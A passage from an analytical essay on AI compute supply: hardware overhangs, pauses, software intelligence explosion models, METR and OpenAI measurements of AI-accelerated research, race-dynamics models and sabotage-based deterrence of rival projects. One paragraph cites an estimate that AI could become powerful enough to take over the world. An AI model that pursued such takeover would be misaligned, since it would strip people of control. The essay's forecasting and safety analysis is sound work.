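They also point out that training can tie up far more hardware than running the finished system. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training and only about eight to run. When a training run ends, its chips become free to run copies. This also weakens the half of Shulman and Sandberg's argument that predicts gradual change, because a developer that spent everything it had on training would still finish with a large reserve of chips. How sudden the change would be depends on the previous model. If that model is almost as good and already runs on most of the developer's other chips, the new copies add little, but they add a great deal if the new model can do important work that no earlier one could.

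OpenAI's later conduct made many people doubt that it believed the argument. Altman tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, and in 2025 OpenAI signed compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion, according to a later note in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*. Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument an excuse and say these plans showed it was hollow.

A company's motives don't determine whether its argument for moving early is right, and a developer that uses every chip on arrival leaves none idle. But the argument also assumes that the hardware would be built anyway. Second Thoughts reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. Chips have become only about 30 percent more cost-effective a year, so most of that growth came from increased spending, and the success of AI products drove most of that spending. Moving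 early used up the available hardware, but it also led companies to build much more. A new method discovered in 2027 could therefore run on far more chips than if AI had attracted less money.

### Whether a pause would store up a jump

People often use the same reasoning to argue against pausing AI development. If governments stopped large training runs for some years while chips kept improving, developers might make up all the lost progress at once when the pause ended. Stein-Perlman argues that this would happen only if the policy ended suddenly or developers evaded it, and if they could then catch up quickly.

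He describes two simple models. In one, developers return to the level they would have reached without a pause. In the other, they resume at their old pace and stay behind by the length of the pause. He expects the real outcome to fall between the two, because a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A pause would also deprive developers of the revenue, talent and AI tools that help them build the next model.

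The size of the jump depends heavily on chip production in the meantime. The table gives four estimates for a three-year pause that begins in late 2026.

| Assumption | Growth in compute available for training |
|---|---|
| Budgets stay the same and chips become 30% more cost-effective a year | 2.2 times |
| Chip output stays at the rate projected for the third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 times |
| The stock keeps doubling every 9 months | 16 times |
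| Three new generations of graphics card, each four times as fast | 64 times |

The last estimate comes from a commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, and it is much too high. The commenter assumed that Nvidia would repeat one card's improvement at running models every year, but new generations of these cards come out about every two years.

The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, which compounds to at least 64-fold in three years. Even a 16-fold increase would therefore not return developers to trend immediately, unless they put a much larger share of the world's chips into a single run than they do now.

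The design of the pause affects which row is most realistic. A ban on all AI development would remove much of the demand for chips, and investment would probably fall. A cap on training runs would let companies keep serving users with existing models. Demand for those services exceeded supply in 2026, so chipmakers would have good reason to keep expanding. A cap is therefore more likely than a ban to leave developers with a lot of computing capacity that they could use for training once the limit is lifted. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the cap in steps.

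People who raise the problem often don't make clear how much they think it proves. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) separates the claim that a pause would do harm overall from the weaker claim that it would help less than it seems to. A jump after the pause supports the weaker claim. To show that a three-year pause does harm overall, one would also have to show that the rushed period afterwards does more harm than the three extra years do good. That might be true if researchers learn most about safety from the most capable models, as OpenAI says they do. Stein-Perlman also thinks safety researchers benefit more from extra time when they have models close to the dangerous level.

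### Overhangs in other technologies

Heninger (2023), in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for the same pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. To count, progress had to follow a clear trend, stop for an outside reason such as a war or a ban, and then quickly catch up with the trend because some important input had kept improving. He found no good example.

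The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Few people spent much money on such cars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner and made the rise more gradual.

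Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, because progress paused and then returned fully to trend. But the pause had a technical cause. The next generation of cable needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. Both cases are closer to Shulman and Sandberg's late breakthrough than to a pause imposed by governments.

The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, and industrial methods improved in between. Heninger couldn't find good data on the cost of alcohol before and after Prohibition, but people drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost. He also mentions nuclear power, which was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules raised costs. Its supporters say looser rules could make new plants about ten times cheaper, but nobody expects costs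 to drop at once to where the 1960s trend would have taken them.

Navies may be a better case. In a discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant looked at the total tonnage of many countries' fleets from 1865 to 2011. The American navy, and perhaps the Italian navy, seemed to show an overhang between the world wars, when treaties limited warships, but the other great powers' navies did not. The American case is suggestive because shipyards and steelworks had other customers, so they could survive a limit on warships. But the United States then rearmed for a world war, so it built far more than it would have in peacetime.

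Heninger gives several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. A ban also drives away investors and researchers, and it reduces demand for the inputs that are supposed to keep improving.

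Heninger's search is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because very few of those technologies went through a pause imposed from outside while their main input kept improving. A reader of AI Impacts' blog added that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which could keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger thinks an overhang after a pause is plausible and worth worrying about, but he doesn't think people should treat it as the most likely outcome.

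### What kind of overhang exists in 2026

Available hardware is already in use, so this looks like the case in which hardware is the last obstacle. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, from conversations with frontier developers, that in April 2026 they were worried they had spent too little on compute. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages at Anthropic, whose attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding tool worse at least three times.

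AI Impacts' definition counts any chips that owners could divert, even those already in use. If the five largest frontier developers had taken over all the running compute they weren't using at the end of 2025, their combined compute would have been only 2 to 2.6 times as large. That is a small overhang compared with the thousandfold increase in the 2014 example. One developer could gain more by also taking compute from the others.

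A developer can also run a new model on the chips that ran its old one, so it can have a very large number of copies running within weeks without buying anything. In that respect every release now comes with an overhang, but the overhang's effect depends on how much better the new model is than the old one.

There is more room to scale up training. With its compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have completed a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent utilisation, nine times the size of Grok 4's. It would have had to stop serving users and train across many sites. With only the half of its fleet that already went to research and training, it could have completed a run four or five times the size of Grok 4's. Either run would have left no compute for experiments, so OpenAI would have needed a good reason to attempt it.

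Buying extra chips is also harder than it was in 2023. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's memory output in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. That leaves less memory to divert from other products before further growth has to wait for new factories.

Better algorithms can increase effective computing capacity without new chips. A method that made every existing chip ten times as productive would in effect add 380 million H100e to the September 2026 stock of 42 million. Chipmakers would need more than ten years to produce that many at the rate projected for the third quarter of 2026. Nobody can measure this kind of overhang in advance, because its size depends on methods that researchers haven't found yet.

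## Whether AI that does research would make existing hardware enough

Human researchers have found most of the methods that make AI chips more productive. If AI systems took over that research, they could improve the software they run on, and the improved systems could do more research on the same chips. A developer might gain more from a few months of such research than from any hardware it could order, because new data centers and chip factories take so long to build. The AI race could be over before the new capacity arrived, in which case the speed of expansion would hardly matter.

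### The software loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI could do every task in AI software research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools that turn a model into an agent.

Forethought, a research organisation, starts with a toy model in which the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling is harder and takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last.

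If the number of papers needed for each doubling rises only from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and they keep getting shorter. Even an endless series of these doublings would fit into eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. Physical limits would stop a real system before then, but perhaps only after enormous gains. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

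Forethought measures this with a quantity called r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It follows that

length of each doubling = length of the previous one × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For illustration, Forethought assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Software then improves 32-fold in about ten weeks if r is 3, or in 300 days if r is 0.7. Even the slower gain is far more than new chips would add, since the world's stock of compute grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

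The one-month figure is a guess. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and expects a huge AI workforce to cut that to a month or two. The workforce would be copies of an AI model, running on the chips used to train it. But the first systems able to do all the research behind these efficiency gains might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's work. In that case, even 10 million copies would equal only a few thousand people.

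### What the past suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, the median improvement on large problems was 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Forethought itself advises treating this estimate with great caution.

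Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought raises these figures because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training, then lowers them because hardware would no longer be growing. Its final range is 0.5 to 2. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at about 50 percent.

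### Experiments need chips

The adjustment for fixed hardware is the most contested step. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and all the historical gains came while they had more and more of it. They may also have been making the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware. With a fixed number of chips there would be no new scales, so good ideas could run out faster.

How much this matters depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for extra compute. In the discussion of a forum post by Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AI researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly if they had a tenth of the compute. That gives the formula

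speed of software progress = labour^0.6 × compute^0.4

because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Under this formula, AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips without limit, though ever less efficiently. Other formulas agree with it for small changes but not for large ones. The table compares it with one in which substitution is harder and one in which every experiment needs a fixed amount of both inputs. Compute stays the same throughout.

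| Research labour | Greenblatt's formula | Harder substitution | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times the speed | 1.4 times | No gain |
| 10 times | 4 times | 2.2 times | No gain |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | 2.5 times | No gain |

The middle column uses 1 ÷ (0.6/labour + 0.4/compute). A developer that doubled its research labour could hardly tell which of the first two columns was right, because the difference between 1.5 and 1.4 would be lost in the noise. But at a thousand times the labour, one formula predicts a transformation and the other a modest gain.

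A fixed supply of compute can also push r below the threshold. Suppose that labour and compute grew equally fast in the image recognition data, and that Greenblatt's formula holds. Once compute stops growing, r falls from 1.4 to 0.6 × 1.4, or 0.84, and progress slows down. But better software also means that experiments need less compute. If each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, r returns to 1.4.

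The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments stay informative. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems doing research could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute. But if ideas have to be tested at the scale of the newest models, more efficient software leads to bigger experiments, and the same chips can't run any more of them.

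Training time is another obstacle, since a new frontier model takes about three months to train. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, but a first doubling within one month seems optimistic unless much of the gain comes from changes that don't need a full training run.

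### Measurements from Anthropic

AI agents now do enough research to provide some direct evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

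The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

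The finding about bottlenecks is the most directly relevant to expansion speed, but outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding also describes a company that expects to keep getting more chips, so it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

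Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. She measures progress in effective compute, which *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten times as much.

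A tenfold gain in labour for a twofold gain in progress is consistent with compute holding research back, but it isn't evidence of this, because Cotra reached the tenfold figure by assuming that experiments need compute. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a 12-fold gain would be independent support if they were reliable. However, in a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR found that such answers provided little evidence, partly because few people took part and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

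Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments also use compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute and assumes that both grow in proportion, which lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to 44 percent.

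That probably understates AI's contribution. If labour grew tenfold, Tadepalli's assumption implies ten times the research compute, in a year when the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold. If Anthropic's research compute instead grew fourfold, the recent pace at OpenAI, his formula attributes about a third of the combined gain to compute. Some of that growth in compute would have happened without AI, so compute's share of the acceleration would be even smaller.

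AI might also have had little to do with the faster pace. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that jump. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 looks much the same, so it may have come from the same training method, adopted later. METR agrees that other causes probably mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI explains most of the faster pace today, for reasons given in the part that Anthropic removed.

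### Measurements from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautioned that its compute had also grown significantly, and that compute might become a more important limit as other bottlenecks eased.

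In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week, but researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, replacing about 85 percent of the lost work. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. This suggests that compute was already scarcer than ideas, although it doesn't show how valuable the extra experiments were.

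OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers what the agents could do alone. In October, they completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that required writing the complex code that serves models to users. People still chose the research priorities. The loop in Forethought's model requires AI to do every task, so these figures describe an earlier stage, when the work left to people can still slow the rest.

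The work left to humans can tightly limit how much AI speeds up research. A reader of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa considered researchers who spend half their time coding, and assumed that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, these researchers could produce only twice as much code, because the other work would then take up all their time.

### When AI would speed up expansion itself

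AI could also increase the supply of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build and run the factories. The odds in the table assume that the faster loops are running as well and that regulation or conflict does not interfere. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
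|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 75% | A further millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 90% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

Better chip designs would raise world chip output, F in the formula for usable capacity, without new factories. If AI doubled the speed of the chips made from each wafer, the 36 million H100e a year projected from late 2026 output would become 72 million, provided memory and packaging kept up. The new chips would also have to use less power per operation, or they would sit unused until more electricity was available. If making and packaging the first chips takes six months and installing them takes three, a design finished in January would add no capacity before October. Improvements that need a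 new manufacturing process would take several years.

Automated construction would shorten the factories' lead time, L, and raise their output, N. The earlier example allowed 39 months to get chips from a new factory, including 30 to build it. If robots halved the building time, the chips would still take 24 months. The robots would first need factories of their own, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly. But once robots could build chip factories, power plants and more robots, expansion could keep speeding up for a long time.

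If AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen see about a 60 percent chance that it will become powerful enough to take over the world before it has raised chip production more than tenfold above trend. They don't think this requires a software explosion, because a single large jump in research speed might be enough. One participant in the discussion objected that AI has always progressed by scaling hardware, spending and algorithms together. Hardware production has always been slower to scale up than algorithms, so past trends already reflect that gap, and the participant saw no reason for it to widen now.

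### When existing chips decide the outcome

Whether software improves faster than hardware expands depends on how fast the loop starts as well as on r. The table shows how much software would improve on fixed chips in 18 months, the time a developer needs to open a new American site with gas turbines. For comparison, a developer whose compute quadruples every year would have eight times as much after those 18 months.

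| Length of first doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 5 times | 11 times |
| 3 months | 7 times | 14 times | 590 times |
| 1 month | 19 times | 100 times | No limit in the model |

If software starts out doubling every six months, as Forethought estimates it does now, new chips matter more than the feedback loop of AI improving AI software, unless r, the returns to software research, is above 1. If the first doubling takes one month, the loop matters more even at an r of 0.5. If it takes three months, which matters more depends on r, which nobody has measured with compute held fixed.

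The existing stock of chips is therefore decisive if AI can do all of the research, small experiments remain useful, and the first doublings come within a month or two. A developer with twice as many chips as its rivals could then run about twice as many AI researchers and experiments, and it would pull further ahead with each improvement. Chips that its rivals received two years later would not help them much.

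Expanding compute is decisive if labour cannot easily substitute for it. In the middle column of the earlier table, a developer with a thousand times the labour works 2.5 times as fast, and doubling its compute as well raises that to 5 times. With Greenblatt's formula, the same doubling would raise its speed by only about a third. Cheap AI labour can therefore make each additional chip more valuable.

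The evidence from 2026 fits this second case better, because people still direct the research and experiments still compete for chips. That could change in the time it takes to develop a data center. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A gas-powered data center started in mid-2026 would be running by then, but one started at the end of 2026 would open about three months too late.

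## How the speed of catching up changes a race

Where new chips can still affect the outcome, the value of a lead in compute depends on how long others would take to match it. Estimates usually give the lead as a ratio. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI had about 2.7 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, which could be a lead of a few months or several years, depending on how fast each company adds compute.

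### From a ratio to a delay

Suppose a leader has r times as much compute as a follower, and both double their compute every d months. The follower will reach the leader's present level after

delay = d × log₂(r)

A fourfold gap in compute is two doublings, so the follower is 14 months behind if compute doubles every seven months. The delay is 18 months at the nine-month pace seen since 2024, and four years if growth slows to a doubling every two years. The leader keeps growing at the same pace in the meantime, so the delay doesn't shrink.

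To catch up, the follower has to grow faster. If it doubles every f months, it gains 1/f doublings a month while the leader gains 1/d, and it draws level after

catch-up time = log₂(r) ÷ (1/f − 1/d)

The table applies this to a fourfold gap with a leader that doubles every seven months.

| Follower doubles every | Follower's growth in a year | Catch-up time | Follower's total growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
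| 3.5 months | 11-fold | 14 months | 16-fold |
| 5 months | 5-fold | 35 months | 128-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 84 months | 16,000-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | Never | – |

In practice, a follower that grows only slightly faster than the leader doesn't catch up, because it would have to quadruple its compute every year for seven years, which nobody could do. Even at the pace of xAI's expansion from Colossus to Colossus 2, roughly tenfold in a year and a half, a follower would need about four years to close a fourfold gap.

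Redirecting existing chips helps more, because it reduces r immediately. If a hyperscaler doubles its lab's compute by taking chips from its cloud business, a fourfold gap becomes twofold, and every catch-up time in the table is halved.

### When compute expands quickly

Fast expansion can make a race calmer. The argument goes:

1. When compute doubles quickly, a given ratio amounts to a short delay.
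2. A lead of a few months brings less profit or power than a lead of several years.
3. Actors therefore gain less by rushing, and can afford more time for safety.

Even a short lead could be worth a great deal if AI systems take over AI research and software improves many times over within months. But a short lead is also easy to lose. A leader that stops for six months uses up almost half of a 14-month lead, but only an eighth of a four-year one.

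Fast expansion can also make a race more frantic:

1. When factories produce a lot of new compute, a rich latecomer can buy a large fleet within a year or two.
2. More actors can therefore enter, and the leader can't be sure which of them will.
3. A leader that fears a surprise will release or deploy systems before they are ready.

At the rate projected for the third quarter of 2026, chipmakers would take under three weeks to produce as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A buyer getting a tenth of world output would need about six months to acquire that much. But it would also need about 18 months to open new sites, even with gas turbines, and satellites can see the construction. A leader should therefore have a year or more of warning about most newcomers, but much less if a hyperscaler reassigned chips it already runs to its own AI lab.

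### When compute expands slowly

If compute doubles every two years, a leader with a fourfold advantage knows that its rivals need four years to build as much as it has now. It can spend some of that time on safety and still be ahead. But the lead in chips won't reassure it if it thinks a rival might find a much better method and overtake it with less compute.

Slow expansion is worrying for different reasons. Chips keep their value for longer when capacity grows slowly, so actors who expect a slowdown have reason to buy as many as they can beforehand, including chips they can't yet use well. Once growth has slowed, a follower can't catch up just by buying chips. If it can't tolerate the leader's advantage, it has to seize compute, steal the leader's models or destroy the leader's data centers. Destroying data centers also does more damage than it would if expansion were fast, because the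 leader needs years to replace them.

The most dangerous time might therefore be when fast growth is slowing, when governments and companies can see that the advantage they have once it has slowed will last.

### More racers and better information

Whether any of this makes developers careless depends on what they gain by winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability equal to its own s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

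A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for that team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

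s = μ ÷ (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks to make up for their weakness. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity e, again with a maximum of 1. The table shows the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1.

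| Teams | No one knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity among five teams reduces these risks to 20, 44 and 45 percent. More teams generally mean more danger, but if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

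The model doesn't include compute or the passage of time, but two of its results favour slow expansion. Risk usually rises if fast expansion brings in more teams. And when teams can see each other's positions, as satellite images and chip sales partly allow, the leader is only as careful as it can be while staying ahead, so it becomes less careful if fast expansion lets followers close the gap.

Real officials might behave much like teams with high enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival. An experiment with human participants, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), suggests that followers may be the larger danger.

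Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy can also prevent teams from building the trust they need to reach agreements, and those agreements might reduce the risk more than secrecy would.

### How much faster competing labs go

Gan (2026) adds compute and time in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. During what Gan calls the takeoff period, three labs start with a model that can do machine-learning engineering by itself and race towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab spends 5 percent of it on safety research and decides how to split the rest between research on more capable models and serving customers.

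Using a powerful model or training a stronger one can cause a catastrophe. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers and builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

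Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. For an industry that sets one pace for everyone, the answer is just the cost of waiting, 0.25 percent a month. For a racing lab it is

N × i + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, i is the cost of waiting, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start helps. The first term is N times the cost of waiting because each lab counts only its own share of the damage from a catastrophe. With three labs it comes to 0.75 percent. The second term, the fear of losing the prize, adds 7.5 percent. A racing lab therefore demands a reduction in danger 33 times as large as the industry as a whole would.

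| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, a head start helps half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, a head start doesn't help | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One pace for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

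The main result is the difference between 18 months and 69 months. Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 percent, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The paper therefore isn't evidence that labs are racing this hard, but it shows that if they are, impatience alone can't explain it and competition for the prize must be most of the reason. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common pace still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the prize accounts for less of the difference.

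In this model, labs that all follow the same pace do almost no capability research while safety knowledge accumulates and their compute grows almost 3,000-fold. A rule that applied to only one lab would have much less effect. If one lab slowed that much, the others would cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk would be 57 percent.

All the labs in the model have equal compute that grows at the same rate, so none of them ever has to catch up. But Gan's formula can still help compare the two arguments about fast expansion. If rivals can quickly match a leader, a head start should help less, which means a lower κ. If newcomers can enter, the number of labs, N, rises. If fast expansion halved κ, then by the formula there would have to be seven labs before each was as unwilling to wait as the original three. This assumes that new labs don't add to the industry's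 total danger at a given pace. If they did, the risk would be higher. Even so, in a commercial race the calming effect of a lower κ could outweigh the effect of more labs. In a military race, a short head start might decide the outcome, and then faster expansion would add racers without lowering κ.

Fast expansion also shortens the delay caused by caution. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research takes 22 months to complete takeoff instead of 18. The delay is only four months because the lab does the later work with more compute. If compute doubled only every two years and takeoff at full speed still took 18 months, the same choice would lengthen takeoff to about 24 months.

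### The threat to disable a rival's project

States have an option that companies lack, which is to attack the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this could keep the peace. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. It might also lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
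2. Rivals would rather sabotage such a project than accept either outcome.
3. They are able to, because frontier AI depends on large, visible data centers and poorly guarded companies.
4. Each state therefore expects an attack if it makes a bid for dominance, and holds back.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and use missiles only if those failed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gave rough odds for the argument, assuming the United States was in the lead. He put a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance on it then delaying the American effort by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance on the United States backing down. Together these multiply to about 25 percent.

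### How fast rebuilding would weaken the threat

An attack on data centers destroys chips that the owner can replace. Suppose it destroys a share k of the leader's chips, but the leader keeps receiving new ones as planned and has powered sites for them. The leader then regains its old level after

recovery time = d × log₂(1 + k)

| Chips destroyed | Compute had been doubling every | Time to regain the old level | Delay relative to plan, one year after the attack |
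|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Half | 24 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| 90% | 9 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 24 months | 22 months | 35 months |

If a state destroyed half of a rival's chips and the rival kept expanding at the current pace, then a year after the attack the rival would be only about three months behind where it would otherwise have been. If compute doubled every two years instead, the rival would be more than a year behind. Fast expansion therefore makes sabotage much less effective, as long as the chip factories and new computing sites survive.

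Sites themselves can take much longer to replace. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore the data in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also describes the sites as still offline. But these were cloud data centers in a war zone, where Amazon may have had little reason to rebuild quickly. Amazon had also committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, so its total capacity could keep growing while the damaged sites stayed shut.

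An attacker would do more lasting damage by targeting whatever takes longest to replace. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a contest in which each state adds chips, electricity, water and skilled workers while trying to degrade the other's supply. These inputs take different amounts of time to expand, so a state with plenty of chips may still be vulnerable to an attack on its power supply. The paper's model has no numbers, but large power transformers and chip factories are likely targets because their lead times are two years or more. An attack on chip factories would also cut off the supply of chips to many other countries, possibly including the attacker's own, so the threat would be less credible.

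### Objections to deterrence, and the replies

Even without these calculations, critics doubted that sabotage would work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers can restart a corrupted training run from the last good version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. In the essay's war games, both sides regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state could rebuild its data centers, move training elsewhere or go underground.

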